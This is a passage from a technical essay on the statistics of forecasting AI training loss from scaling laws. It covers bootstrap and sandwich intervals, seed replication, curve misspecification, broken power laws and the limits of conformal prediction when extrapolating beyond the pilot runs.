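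In *M3*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used this method for a model that generates sequences of stock-market orders. They trained five model sizes, from 10 million to 1.27 billion parameters, on four amounts of data each, with one run per combination. They fitted the Chinchilla law to the 20 losses and refitted it to 2,000 resampled datasets. The 95% intervals were 0.259 to 0.510 for α, 0.193 to 0.456 for β, and 4.972 to 5.562 for the floor. The interval for the floor is 0.59 wide, while the fitted loss of their largest run is only 0.45 above the estimated floor.

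Zhang and colleagues warn that the intervals are conditional on the assumed law and omit run-to-run variation in training, because each configuration has only one result. The second point is slightly too pessimistic, since each residual does include the random variation of its own run. But it also includes any misfit of the curve, and one run per configuration is not enough to separate the two or to check whether small models are noisier than large ones. The procedure pools all 20 residuals as if they were equally noisy. With five fitted parameters, it probably also makes the intervals about 13% too narrow, if the robust fit behaves like least squares.

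The wild bootstrap keeps each residual with its own run and multiplies it by a random number with mean zero and variance one, in the simplest case +1 or −1. The artificial data therefore keep each run's noise level. *Recent Developments in Inference* (2021) notes that the method assumes symmetric noise. That assumption is doubtful for training runs that an instability can ruin. Horowitz describes a version that preserves the skewness of each residual by using multipliers of −0.62 and 1.62 with probabilities of 72% and 28%.

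For a straight line, the variance of the wild-bootstrap forecast is exactly White's estimator, Σh_j²e_j², so it has the same downward bias. The benefit comes from resampling the t statistic instead of the forecast. In each artificial dataset, the forecaster divides the forecast's error by the sandwich standard error computed from that dataset, then uses the spread of these ratios in place of the usual multiplier. If the standard error is unreliable, the ratios spread out and the interval widens.

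In Kranz's simulations on 1,371 of the coefficients, wild bootstraps had fewer excess rejections than HC1 and HC2 but more than HC3. He used a variant that fits the model under a hypothesised value, flips the signs of the residuals from that fit, and rejects the value if few of the resampled t statistics are as large as the observed one. Five runs have only 32 sign patterns. If the residuals share one scale factor, flipping none or all of the signs reproduces the size of the observed statistic, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 6.25%. The developer could then not reject any forecast at the 5% level, so her 95% interval would be infinitely long, and she would need at least six runs to get a finite one.

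The theory behind these methods also assumes far more runs than parameters. *Wild Bootstrap Inference for Linear Regressions with Many Covariates* (2025) notes that the usual robust variance estimators require the ratio of parameters to observations to approach zero. It offers a modified wild bootstrap that allows the number of parameters to grow with the number of observations, but its proof is still for large samples. The developer's ratio is 2/5, or 3/5 if she also estimates the floor.

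A bootstrap of the fit gives only a confidence interval, and Bryant and Liu warn that this understates the uncertainty of a new result. If the developer had 100 seeds at each scale, all with noise of 0.02, her 95% bootstrap interval would be ±0.008 and would contain the result of a single new run only 29% of the time.

She can fix this by adding a random noise term to each resampled forecast, but she needs a source for that term. The residual bootstrap takes it from the pilot runs, which assumes that a run of 10^22 operations is as noisy as the pilot runs. The wild bootstrap can't supply it, because it ties each residual to its own run and there is no residual at the target. Sandwich estimators can't supply it either, for the same reason.

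### More seeds and more checkpoints

Repeating runs with new seeds both reduces the noise and measures it. The average of m independent runs has a variance of σ²/m, so nine seeds would reduce the noise of the largest run from 0.06 to 0.02. The eight extra runs would use over five times as much compute as the whole pilot study, though only 8% as much as the target run.

Two extra runs at the largest scale reduce the standard error from 0.088 to 0.056, about what perfect weighting achieves without the extra runs.

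When the noise is equal across scales, repeating the small runs is the more efficient use of compute. For a fixed compute budget, the best number of seeds at scale j is proportional to |h_j|σ_j/√c_j, where c_j is the compute used by one run. Repeating the smallest run ten times instead of once lowers the forecast's standard error from 0.039 to 0.034. A second copy of the largest run achieves the same reduction but uses eleven times as much compute.

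Repeats also solve the problem that leverage creates for sandwich estimators. With several seeds at each scale, the developer can estimate each variance from the differences between seeds, which don't depend on the fitted line. If s_j² is the sample variance at scale j and m_j the number of seeds, then

Σh_j²s_j²/m_j

is correct on average for any pattern of unequal noise. Five seeds at every scale would give her an interval of about ±0.10 when the largest run is noisy. This includes a t multiplier of 2.6, since most of the uncertainty rests on the five seeds at one scale. The four extra copies of the pilot study would cost about 6% of the target run.

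Few scaling studies train several seeds per configuration. Bryant and Liu trained ten per configuration for small image classifiers but only one in their three more expensive experiments, and they describe using a single seed as standard practice. Even many seeds would not reveal errors that all runs share, such as those from using the same test questions.

Averaging over the last checkpoints of each run takes almost no compute by comparison. Heineman and colleagues found that it improved forecasts of loss on most tasks. The clearest gain was on an average of six mathematics tasks, where the error fell from 11.3% to 2.3%. On the average of all 30 tasks, it fell only from 1.03% to 0.86%. They caution that averaging removes just one of many sources of noise, since all the checkpoints of a run share its seed and data order.

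Suppose half the noise variance in the developer's runs comes from the seed and half from the choice of checkpoint. Averaging ten checkpoints with independent fluctuations then reduces her standard error from 0.039 to 0.029, and no number of checkpoints can bring it below 0.028. The averaged score still counts as one observation, because entering the ten checkpoints as separate runs would treat their shared seed noise as independent and understate its contribution to the variance by a factor of ten.

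### The bias that remains

Weighting, sandwich standard errors, bootstraps and replication all deal with the variance of the forecast. They don't correct bias from poor tuning or a wrong curve, and when the forecast is biased, some of them make the interval's coverage worse.

In the earlier case, poor tuning leaves the two smallest runs 0.06 and 0.03 too high. If the largest run again has noise of 0.06, ordinary least squares puts the forecast 0.072 too low. With the correct variance, its 95% interval is ±0.173 and has 87% coverage. Weighted least squares relies more on the smallest run, so its forecast is 0.104 too low. Its interval is also narrower, at ±0.108, and coverage falls to 53% even though every weight is correct. If the developer keeps the ordinary fit but trains ten seeds at every scale with the same poor tuning, the interval shrinks to ±0.055 and coverage falls to 27%.

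## When the fitted curve has the wrong shape

Poor tuning biases a forecast by shifting the pilot results, but a fitted curve with the wrong shape biases it even if every run is perfectly tuned. A bend too slight to see in five runs is enough to push the coverage of the developer's interval far below its nominal level.

### A slight bend

Suppose the true relation is the developer's straight line plus 0.01·(u − 19)². A compute exponent of 0.178 at 10^19 operations then falls to 0.169 at 10^20 and 0.152 at 10^22. Her data would bend by about this much over the pilot range if she assumed a floor that was too low by only 16% of the excess loss at 10^19.

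The bend adds 0.01, 0.0025, 0, 0.0025 and 0.01 to the five expected results. The straight line closest to these additions is flat at 0.005, so the bend moves no result more than 0.005 away from the best line, a quarter of the noise in a single run. At 10^22, however, it adds 0.09. The fitted line picks up only 0.005 of that, so the forecast is on average 0.085 too low, or about 8% of the excess loss. In general, if the truth departs from a straight line by δ(u), the bias of the forecast is

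Σh_jδ(u_j) − δ(u*).

What matters for coverage is the size of the bias relative to the forecast's standard error. Call this ratio b. With normal noise of known variance, a nominal 95% confidence interval has a coverage of

Φ(1.96 − b) − Φ(−1.96 − b),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Coverage is 83% when the bias is one standard error, 48% at two and 15% at three. The developer's standard error is 0.039, so b is 2.2 and her coverage is 41%. Her 95% prediction interval does slightly better, at 51%, because it also allows for the new run's noise.

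If she estimates the noise from her residuals, the larger t multiplier raises the confidence interval's coverage to about 69%, but only while she has so few runs.

The table shows how the same bend affects the interval with known noise at other targets.

| Compute of the new run | Forecast minus truth | Standard error | Coverage of the 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | +0.005 | 0.009 | 91% |
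| 10^20 | −0.005 | 0.015 | 94% |
| 10^21 | −0.035 | 0.027 | 74% |
| 10^22 | −0.085 | 0.039 | 41% |
| 10^24 | −0.245 | 0.064 | 3% |

Far from the pilot runs, the bias grows with the square of the distance, while the standard error grows only linearly. Checking the interval near the pilot scales would therefore provide almost no information about its coverage at the target.

A test for curvature would not help either. If the developer fits a parabola, the standard error of the curvature coefficient is 0.021, so the true value of 0.01 is less than half a standard error from zero. A test at the 5% level would detect the curvature 7.5% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, she would need 36 seeds at every scale, which would take about half the compute of the target run. With that many seeds, the straight-line forecast would be off by 13 standard errors.

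She could avoid the bias by forecasting with the parabola, but its standard error at the target is 0.186. The straight line's root-mean-square error, including its bias, is only 0.094. If she cares only about accuracy, the straight line is the better choice, even though its shape is wrong and its interval is invalid.

### What more pilot runs converge on

Extra seeds at the same scales only narrow the interval around the wrong value. With two seeds per scale, coverage in the example falls from 41% to 13%, and with four it is below 1%. The forecast converges to the value of the projection g0 at the target, and Saumard's theorem also measures error relative to g0.

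The projection depends on the choice of pilot scales. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, show that when the true relation is nonlinear, the slope of the best linear approximation changes with the distribution of the predictor. If the developer leaves out her smallest run, the projection at 10^22 rises by 0.0125, which reduces the bias from 0.085 to 0.0725. Two teams that study the same models at different scales can therefore get very narrow intervals around different numbers, neither of which is the true expected result.

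Robust (sandwich) standard errors do not solve this problem. Buja and colleagues explain that these standard errors remain valid in large samples when the relation is nonlinear, provided that the scales are random and the quantity of interest is the projection. Random scales matter because a different sample of scales gives a different line, even without noise. According to *Misspecified regressions with mixed regressors* (2026), robust standard errors tend to overstate how much the estimate varies when the predictor values are fixed.

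The developer's example shows how little this helps. If her runs had no noise, she would get the same forecast every time, but White's formula would still give a standard error of 0.009 because it treats the misfit as noise. That is more than the forecast's actual variation of zero, but only about a tenth of its error of 0.085. *Misspecified regressions with mixed regressors* cites a 2006 objection by the statistician David Freedman that a robust standard error can measure the uncertainty of an estimate without making the estimated quantity meaningful. The objection applies here because the projection at 10^22 is useful to a forecaster only as an estimate of the true value.

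### Rival curves on nine sets of runs

Real scaling data rarely show which curve is right. Bryant and Liu fitted six formulas to nine sets of runs, ranging from small image classifiers to language models. They held back roughly the 10% of runs with the most compute, fitted each formula to the rest and measured its error on those they had held back. They then repeated the test, holding back the runs with the most unique data instead.

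Their own eight-parameter formula adds an overfitting term to the Chinchilla law and caps the loss at that of a model that has learned nothing. Alternatives include the Muennighoff law, which discounts repeated data; the Farseer law, whose exponent for data depends on model size; and a power law with two changes of slope.

The table gives root-mean-square errors in the logarithm of the loss, so 0.10 is an error of about 10%. "Fit" is the error when the formula is fitted to all the runs, and "held out" is the error on the highest-compute runs when they are excluded from the fit. TinyStories is a collection of simple children's stories.

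| Formula | Chinchilla runs, fit | Chinchilla runs, held out | TinyStories, fit | TinyStories, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla law | 0.018 | 0.023 | 0.137 | 0.167 |
| Muennighoff law | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.085 | 0.079 |
| Farseer law | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.261 | 0.127 |
| Power law with two breaks | 0.064 | 0.067 | 0.196 | 0.336 |
| Bryant and Liu's formula | 0.014 | 0.008 | 0.076 | 0.183 |

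On the Chinchilla runs, four of these formulas fit about equally well, but their held-out errors differ by a factor of almost three. On TinyStories, Bryant and Liu's formula fits best, but its held-out error is more than twice that of the Muennighoff law. Bryant and Liu refitted both formulas to 200 resampled sets of runs, and the Muennighoff law predicted the large runs better in 94% of them. The Farseer law fits TinyStories worst of the five but has the second-lowest held-out error.

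A good fit was usually a better guide than this. Bryant and Liu's formula fits best on all nine sets and has the lowest held-out error in 16 of the 18 tests. But TinyStories shows that the best-fitting curve can fail badly, and a forecaster with no large runs to check against would not know whether hers would fail. These tests also extrapolate only a short way. In a separate test on seven large language models, the targets used 1.7 to 5.4 times as much compute as the largest fitted run, compared with 100 times in the developer's example.

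The comparison also includes a real case of an interval narrowing around the wrong answer. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the Chinchilla law had a held-out error of 0.331, so it typically missed by a factor of about 1.4. Across the 200 refits, 95% of the errors were between 0.328 and 0.334. The refitted curves were evidently close to each other and all wrong, so a bootstrap interval would have looked very precise. This case somewhat exaggerates the contrast between the narrow interval and the large error, because the resampling treats checkpoints from the same run as independent, and Bryant and Liu chose MNIST partly to study overfitting, which the Chinchilla law cannot represent.

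There is no consensus on a better shape. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, found that a power law with breaks extrapolated best on 69% of image classification tasks and 75% of language tasks. In Bryant and Liu's tests it was among the worst, probably in part because they had to combine model size, data and compute into one variable to use it. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes another family of curves and reports that it extrapolates considerably better than rival formulas. Each of the three papers reports that its own formula performs best, which is a reason to be wary of treating any of them as the true curve.

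### Trends that change

So far the bend has been gradual. A broken scaling law changes from one exponent to another around a particular scale. With a single break, the form used by Caballero and colleagues is

L = E + A·C^(−a)·(1 + (C/C₁)^(1/f))^(−c·f).

The exponent is a at scales well below the break at C₁ and a + c at scales well above it. A smaller f makes the break sharper.

Suppose the developer's exponent halves from 0.178 to 0.089 around 10^21 operations, with f = 0.5. At her largest pilot run, the break changes the logarithm of the excess loss by only 0.0004, about a fiftieth of the noise. At 10^22 operations, the break raises that logarithm by 0.205. Her forecast there is more than five standard errors too low, and the 95% interval with known noise contains the true value about once in 2,000 repetitions.

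Caballero and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers. Performance began to improve much faster at around 415 training examples, and they could extrapolate the curve accurately only if they included runs with at least 720 examples. They then replaced the real results with a noiseless simulation, equivalent to averaging over infinitely many seeds. They still needed points at 415 examples or more, so they could not predict the curve past the break without data that reached it.

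Breaks also occur in more practical tasks. In *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science*, Großmann, Grunert and Runge (2026) trained neural networks to predict how metals respond to light, using between 2,500 and 160,000 materials. The exponent for data rose from 0.15–0.18 to 0.38–0.42 after a break at 27,000 to 52,000 materials, depending on the model. For one of these models, extending the shallow trend to 160,000 materials would overestimate the loss by about 35%. That forecast would be too pessimistic, whereas the one in the developer's example is too optimistic, so a forecaster can't correct for breaks by always adjusting in the same direction.

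The break also depended on model size. Großmann and colleagues fixed model size at about 10 million parameters in these runs. With about 1 million parameters, a single power law described the effect of data well, but the break reappeared in larger models. A forecaster who varies only one resource may therefore see a different curve shape from one who scales model and data together.

In double descent, a model's test error first falls as the model grows, then rises around the size at which the model is just large enough to fit its training data exactly, and then falls again. An ordinary power law can't reproduce this because it only falls. A broken power law can, but if the data stop partway through the rise, the fitted curve keeps rising forever, as Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) show in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*.

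Double descent is probably a smaller risk for a well-run scaling study. Bryant and Liu did not see it in their experiments. They suggest this is because they recorded the lowest validation loss during each run, which suppresses the peak, and because the peak is narrow enough to fall between the model sizes they tested.

### Why pilot runs cannot rule out a break

The difficulty is more general than any of these examples. The developer cannot construct a valid interval of finite length for 10^22 operations if all of the following are true:

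1. She computes the interval only from results at 10^20 operations or below.
2. If two relations agree at all those scales and have the same noise there, they produce pilot results with the same distribution, and therefore intervals with the same distribution.
3. For any relation she considers possible, she must also allow for others that agree with it up to 10^20 and differ from it at 10^22 by an arbitrary amount.

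If the interval has at least 95% coverage under each of two such relations, it misses each relation's value at 10^22 at most 5% of the time, so it contains both values at least 90% of the time. Whenever it contains both, it is at least as long as the gap between them. If one relation continues as a power law and the other has its exponent halve abruptly at 10^21, the gap is 0.205. The developer's 95% confidence interval with known noise is only 0.153 long, so it can't have 95% coverage under both. If the gap can be arbitrarily large, no finite length is enough. More seeds would not help, because the argument holds however noisy the pilot runs are.

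The first two statements are a description of the problem and a fact about probability, so a forecaster who wants a finite interval has to reject the third. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, likewise note that the distribution of the data does not determine the relation outside the observed range, so extrapolation is impossible without further assumptions. One option is to assume a straight line. Pfister and Bühlmann make the weaker assumption that the slope, or a higher derivative, stays within the range of values it takes over the observed scales.

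Even this assumption can fail in the example with the slight bend. Suppose the developer knew the true curve exactly from 10^18 to 10^20. Its slope there is between −0.43 and −0.39 per factor of ten, so the assumption implies that the logarithm of the excess loss falls by 0.78 to 0.86 between 10^20 and 10^22. It actually falls by 0.74, because the curve keeps getting flatter. If she bounded the second derivative instead, she would get exactly the right answer, because that derivative is constant in this example. But in practice she would have to estimate it from five noisy runs, and the estimate would be hard to distinguish from zero.

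Lee and colleagues trained a network on artificial scaling curves, some with breaks, to forecast the rest of a curve from its beginning. When the observed part of a curve ended in a decline, they explicitly excluded any new break afterward, because "almost anything could happen" after one and the forecasts would be too uncertain to be useful. This is a sensible choice for a forecasting tool, but its intervals therefore don't account for the risk of an unexpected break.

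### How far regularity and theory go

Scaling curves have some regularity, though less for benchmark scores than for test loss. Kaplan and colleagues found trends that spanned more than seven orders of magnitude, and Caballero and colleagues say that test loss on the training distribution typically, but not always, follows a power law.

A long straight record is strong evidence against gradual bends. Over the developer's two orders of magnitude, a curvature of 0.01 moves the results at most 0.005 from the best straight line. If her runs were spread evenly over seven orders of magnitude, the same curvature would move the results at the ends by about 0.08, four times the noise in a single run. Seeing no such bend would limit how much a curve of the same kind could plausibly bend over the next two orders of magnitude.

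The record is weaker evidence against sudden breaks. Suppose breaks occur at random, at a constant rate per factor of ten in compute. Even at a rate of 0.43, a curve would have a 5% chance of getting through seven factors of ten without a break, and the chance of a break in the next two would be 58%. Many published curves together are much better evidence than one, but they often share architectures and data sources, so they are not independent. Researchers may also be less likely to publish a messy curve. Like any fitted law, the record also holds only for particular training recipes.

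Theory might do better if it explained why the curve must be a power law. One mechanism that Zhao and Ren describe assumes that some features are much more common in training data than others. The r-th most common feature appears in a training sample with probability proportional to r^(−ζ), and once the model has seen it, the loss falls by an amount proportional to r^(−β). After D independent samples, the model has seen most features up to a rank proportional to D^(1/ζ). The unseen features contribute a total excess loss proportional to D^(−(β−1)/ζ), which is a power law in D.

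But the derivation assumes power laws for the features to get a power law for the loss. The loss at the target depends on features so rare that they hardly appear in the pilot runs' training data. If the importance of these features falls off faster than that of the common ones, the exponent changes at the scale where they begin to matter. If the number of features is finite, the excess loss eventually falls exponentially. The theory therefore replaces an assumption about the loss at larger scales with one about rare features in the data. Researchers may be able to check the new assumption without training the large model, for example by counting how often rare features occur, but measuring how much each contributes to the loss is harder.

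Zhao and Ren's other main mechanism concerns model size. For a sufficiently smooth target, they derive an upper bound on the approximation error that falls as a power of the number of parameters. The actual error curve can still bend or break below that bound.

The record and the theory could justify a limit on how far the true relation departs from a straight line, but they don't justify treating the line as exact. Suppose the developer assumes that the relation is a parabola with a curvature between −0.01 and 0.01. The bias of her forecast is then at most 0.085, and with known noise she gets at least 95% coverage by widening her confidence interval from ±0.076 to ±0.149. If she also wants to cover the case where the exponent halves at 10^21 instead of the curve bending gradually, she needs ±0.27. She would have to take these limits from longer series of similar models, because her own pilot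 runs measure the curvature with a standard error twice as large as the limit.

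## Conformal prediction intervals beyond the observed scales

The developer could try to measure her forecast error instead of deriving it from assumptions about the curve. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, builds an interval from the errors that a fitted curve makes on runs left out of the fit. Its guarantee holds even if the curve has the wrong shape and the noise is not normal. But it requires the observations to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, and a target beyond the pilot scales violates this.

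### Split conformal prediction

Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2017), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, recommend a version called split conformal prediction:

1. Divide the runs at random into a fitting set and a calibration set of n runs.
2. Fit the curve ĝ to the fitting set only.
3. For each calibration run, compute the absolute error R_i = |Y_i − ĝ(u_i)|.
4. For a nominal level of 1 − α, let k be (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and let q be the k-th smallest error.
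5. Report ĝ(u) ± q as the prediction interval for a new run at scale u.

If the n calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable, the interval contains the new result with probability at least 1 − α. If ties between errors also have probability zero, this probability is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so the interval is not needlessly wide.

The proof uses only the ranks of the errors. The curve does not depend on the calibration runs or the new run, so their n + 1 errors are exchangeable too. The new run's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. It is among the k smallest with probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α by the choice of k. In that case it is at most q, so the interval contains the new run's result.

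The split matters because a curve lies closer to the runs used to fit it than to new ones. Lei and colleagues warn that intervals built from the residuals of the fitted runs can have far too little coverage.

### How many calibration runs an interval needs

If k is greater than n, there is no k-th smallest error, and the interval is infinitely long. The interval is finite only if n is at least (1 − α)/α. A forecaster who wants separate limits for forecasts that are too high and too low has to allow α/2 in each tail, which requires about twice as many runs.

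| Nominal level | Minimum runs, absolute errors | Minimum runs, each tail separately |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 9 |
| 90% | 9 | 19 |
| 95% | 19 | 39 |

The developer has five runs. If she fits her line to two of them, the other three support a level of at most 75%.

Full conformal prediction avoids the split. For every candidate result y at the target, the forecaster adds y to the data, refits the curve to all n + 1 points and keeps y if its residual is among the k smallest. This gives the same guarantee but does not help the developer, because a candidate at 10^22 operations pulls the fitted line strongly towards itself. Raising the candidate by 1 increases its own residual by only 0.21, while the residual of the run at 10^20 changes by 0.29. A sufficiently extreme candidate therefore never has the largest of the six residuals, so at any coverage level above 67% the interval is infinitely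 long.

Even with enough runs, the guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With nine independent calibration runs and a nominal level of 90%, one set in 20 gives an interval whose actual coverage is below 72%.

### Why a larger target breaks the guarantee

Exchangeability would require the new run to be drawn from the same collection as the earlier ones, so that shuffling the runs would not change their joint distribution. This fails when a developer forecasts a larger run, because the new run is always the largest and always comes last.

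Coverage can fall well below the target beyond the pilot scales even when the fitted curve has the right form. Suppose the true relation is a straight line, the noise is 0.02 everywhere, and the developer keeps the line from her original five runs and calibrates it on hundreds of extra runs at the same five scales. Her 95% conformal interval is valid for new runs spread over those scales, where the typical forecast error is 0.024. At 10^22, errors in the slope raise the typical error to 0.044, but the interval is no wider, so its coverage is only about 70%. The textbook interval widens with distance from the pilot scales and has exactly 95% coverage in this case.

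If the relation has the slight bend from the earlier example, the conformal interval's coverage at 10^22 drops below 20%, compared with 51% for the textbook prediction interval with known noise. The extra runs measure the error at the pilot scales precisely but provide little information about the error at the target.

*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) also states, for scientific applications, that conformal intervals do not control extrapolation outside the range of the calibration data. Pfister and Bühlmann found on real datasets that standard prediction intervals, including conformalized ones, kept reasonable coverage for slight extrapolation but had too little further out. Their own intervals, which rely on bounds for the curve's derivatives, became too wide instead.

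### The simulation with 61% and 90% coverage

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply split conformal prediction to scaling laws, using errors in the logarithm of the loss. They prove that the method has valid marginal coverage for any previously fitted law "without distributional assumptions". The earlier figure of 61% joint coverage for least-squares 95% intervals comes from their simulation, modelled on the Pythia language models. In the same simulation, their 90% conformal intervals had 89.7% joint coverage.

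The theorem cannot explain the 89.7% joint coverage, because the theorem requires exchangeability and guarantees only marginal coverage. If five independent intervals had a joint coverage of 89.7%, each would have a coverage of about 98%, far above its nominal level. A conformal method can target joint coverage directly, as *Scaling-Score Conformal Prediction for Multi-Target Regression* (2026) does, but that is a different guarantee. The 89.7% therefore depends on how the simulated errors behave at larger scales, and the errors of real models may behave differently.

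The 61% makes the failure of the least-squares intervals look larger than it is, because their joint coverage would be below 95% even if each interval were valid. The difference in nominal levels makes the failure look smaller, because 90% least-squares intervals would be narrower and contain even fewer results.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi call the least-squares intervals confidence intervals. If they compared these with individual noisy losses, some of the misses occurred because confidence intervals leave out the noise in new results, not because of extrapolation. For example, even with known noise, the developer's 95% confidence interval at 10^19, in the middle of her pilot runs, would contain only 58% of new results.

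They also state that least-squares intervals have too little coverage whenever the extrapolation distance exceeds the scale of the training residuals. This can't hold in general, because the textbook prediction interval keeps its 95% coverage at any distance when its assumptions are true.

### Calibrating on forecasts of larger runs

Bryant and Liu calibrate on errors from extrapolation, since that is the forecaster's task. They sort the runs by the resource they want to extrapolate, such as compute, and fit the curve to the lowest 40%. They then predict the loss of every run above this cut and record each error, ln L̂ − ln L, where L̂ is the predicted loss. They repeat this, raising the cut five percentage points at a time to 85%.

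For a 90% interval, they pool all the errors and find the values q₊ and q₋ that leave about 5% of them in the upper and lower tails. The interval for a new run is

[L̂·e^(−q₊), L̂·e^(−q₋)].

If the curve has tended to predict losses that are too low for larger runs, the interval shifts upward to compensate. An interval calibrated on randomly chosen runs would not reflect this trend.

However, the procedure has no finite-sample guarantee, because the errors are not exchangeable with the error of the final forecast. With 200 runs, the ten cuts produce 750 errors, but these come from only 120 different runs. The largest 30 runs appear ten times each and account for 40% of the errors. Errors from the same cut also share a fitted curve, so an error in that curve can shift all of them in the same direction. The final forecast uses a different curve, fitted to all the runs.

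The jackknife reuses data in a similar way, leaving out one run at a time and refitting the curve to the rest. Lei and colleagues explain that it has no finite-sample guarantee either, and that even with large samples it is valid only under conditions on the fitting method. To combine N random splits validly, they compute an interval from each split at level 1 − α/N and keep only the part common to all. For ten splits and a 90% interval, each split would need a level of 99% and therefore at least 99 calibration runs. Since only 15% of the runs lie above Bryant and Liu's last cut, a forecaster would need 660 runs in total. Bryant and Liu's cuts also follow scale instead of being random, so exchangeability would still fail.

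The recorded forecasts also tend to be easier than the real one. Suppose the developer had 200 runs spaced evenly in log compute from 10^18 to 10^20, and her target lies beyond the largest run by the full width of that range. Only 8% of the recorded errors come from forecasts that reach as far relative to their own fitted range, and no recorded forecast covers more than a factor of 16 in compute. A 90% interval leaves out 10% of the errors, so it could exclude all of the most relevant 8%.

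With the slight bend, her straight-line forecast for 10^22 would be about 0.087 too low. The upper limit of the nested-cut interval would be only about 0.045 above the forecast, so the interval would contain the new result about 3% of the time. She could infer the direction of the bias from the smaller forecasts, but not its size at 10^22.

Keeping only the long-distance errors would leave too few for calibration. *Interpretable models for forecasting high-dimensional functional time series* (2026) calibrates each forecast distance separately on a 49-year series. This leaves 11 years of errors for forecasts one year ahead but only two for forecasts ten years ahead, and two errors support a coverage level of at most 67%.

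Bryant and Liu plot their intervals but report no coverage rate. For all four formulas, the intervals are wider on TinyStories than on the Chinchilla runs, which is reasonable given how much harder TinyStories is to fit. For the seven large language models outside the fitted range, their own formula and the Farseer law gave accurate forecasts with narrow intervals, while the Chinchilla law predicted losses that were too high and had wider intervals. Seven runs are too few to check 90% coverage, because intervals with a true coverage of 65% could still contain all seven results about 5% of the time.

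### Reweighting for a shift in scale

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) drops the requirement that the new run's scale come from the same distribution as the calibration scales. The method still assumes that the relation between scale and result, including the noise, is the same for the new run as for the calibration runs.

Let w(u) be the probability of scale u in the target distribution divided by its probability in the calibration distribution. For a new run at scale u, calibration error i gets the weight

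p_i = w(u_i)/(Σw(u_j) + w(u)),

and the remaining weight goes to an infinitely large error. The limit q is the smallest value for which the errors up to q have a total weight of at least 1 − α. If the new run is more likely to be large, errors from large calibration runs count more.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. They fitted a linear regression and drew a test set with a different mix of conditions. Ordinary 90% conformal intervals covered 82.2% of the test points, and reweighting raised this to 90.8%. With weights estimated from the data instead of the true ones, coverage was 91.0%. But reweighting also made coverage vary more between trials, because a few heavily weighted observations contain less information than many equally weighted ones. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where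 w is the weight of each observation.

The method requires that any scale that can occur in the target distribution can also occur in the calibration distribution. The wing experiment met this requirement because both sets came from the same measurements. The developer's calibration runs all have at most 10^20 operations, so for a target of 10^22 they all get zero weight. All the weight goes to the infinite error, and her interval is infinitely long.

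Reweighting also requires the forecaster to fix the target distribution in advance. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) distinguishes this case from feedback shift, in which the distribution of new inputs depends on the data already collected. If a developer chooses a larger target because her pilot results look promising, she creates feedback shift, and the ordinary weights no longer correct for it.

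### How much coverage a shift can cost

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, take another approach. They let the forecaster give each calibration run a fixed weight w_i between 0 and 1, and they bound the coverage that a violation of exchangeability can cost:

lost coverage ≤ Σw̃_i · d_TV(R(Z), R(Zⁱ)), where w̃_i = w_i/(1 + Σw_j).

R(Z) is the list of errors for all runs including the new one, and R(Zⁱ) is the same list after swapping the new run with run i. The total variation distance d_TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The distance between R(Z) and R(Zⁱ) is zero if the swap does not change the list's distribution. Ordinary conformal prediction sets every weight to 1.

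For a fixed curve and independent runs, each distance in the sum is at most 2d_i − d_i², where d_i is the distance between the error distributions of run i and the new run. Suppose the developer has 19 calibration runs and a curve that is exactly right over the pilot scales but 0.01 too low at the target. With normal noise of 0.02, d_i is 0.058, so coverage can fall by at most 11 points. Her 95% interval is guaranteed at least 84% coverage, and its actual coverage is about 92%. If the curve is 0.085 too low, as with the slight bend, d_i is 0.95 and the guaranteed coverage is practically zero.

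She can't calculate this bound in practice, because d_i depends on the error at 10^22. Barber and colleagues recommend choosing weights from prior knowledge about which observations resemble the new one. They also note that if the new observation is nothing like the earlier ones, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

When the distribution drifts gradually, a forecaster can give more weight to recent observations, which in a scaling study would be the largest runs, by setting w_i = ρ^(n+1−i) for some ρ below 1. If the distance from the new observation's distribution grows by at most ε with each step back, the lost coverage is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). But a 90% interval is finite only if the weights add up to at least 9, which requires ρ to be at least 0.9. The bound is then at least 20ε, so a drift of half a percentage point per step could reduce coverage by 10 points.

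Barber and colleagues compared three methods at nominal 90% coverage: ordinary full conformal prediction, the same method with decaying weights on the errors, and a version that also fits the curve by weighted least squares. The table gives each method's average coverage in two simulations and on Australian electricity data.

| Data | Ordinary | Weighted errors | Weighted errors and fit |
|---|---|---|---|
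| Gradual drift | 83.8% | 88.8% | 90.7% |
| Two abrupt changes | 83.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Electricity transfers | 85.2% | 89.0% | 89.3% |

In these tests, the methods forecast the next observation in a long series and soon had data from after each change. If the latest abrupt change was k observations ago, coverage falls by at most ρ^k. If a scaling law breaks between the largest pilot run and the target, k is zero, and the bound allows a complete loss of coverage.

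### Scaling errors by the estimated noise

An ordinary split conformal interval has the same width at every scale. If noise is unequal, it is too wide where results are precise and too narrow where they are noisy, even when its average coverage is right. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Image Regression Models* (2026) describes a common remedy, scaled conformal prediction, in which the forecaster divides each calibration error by an estimate σ̂(u_i) of its typical size. If q is the appropriate quantile of these scaled errors, the interval is

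ĝ(u) ± q·σ̂(u).

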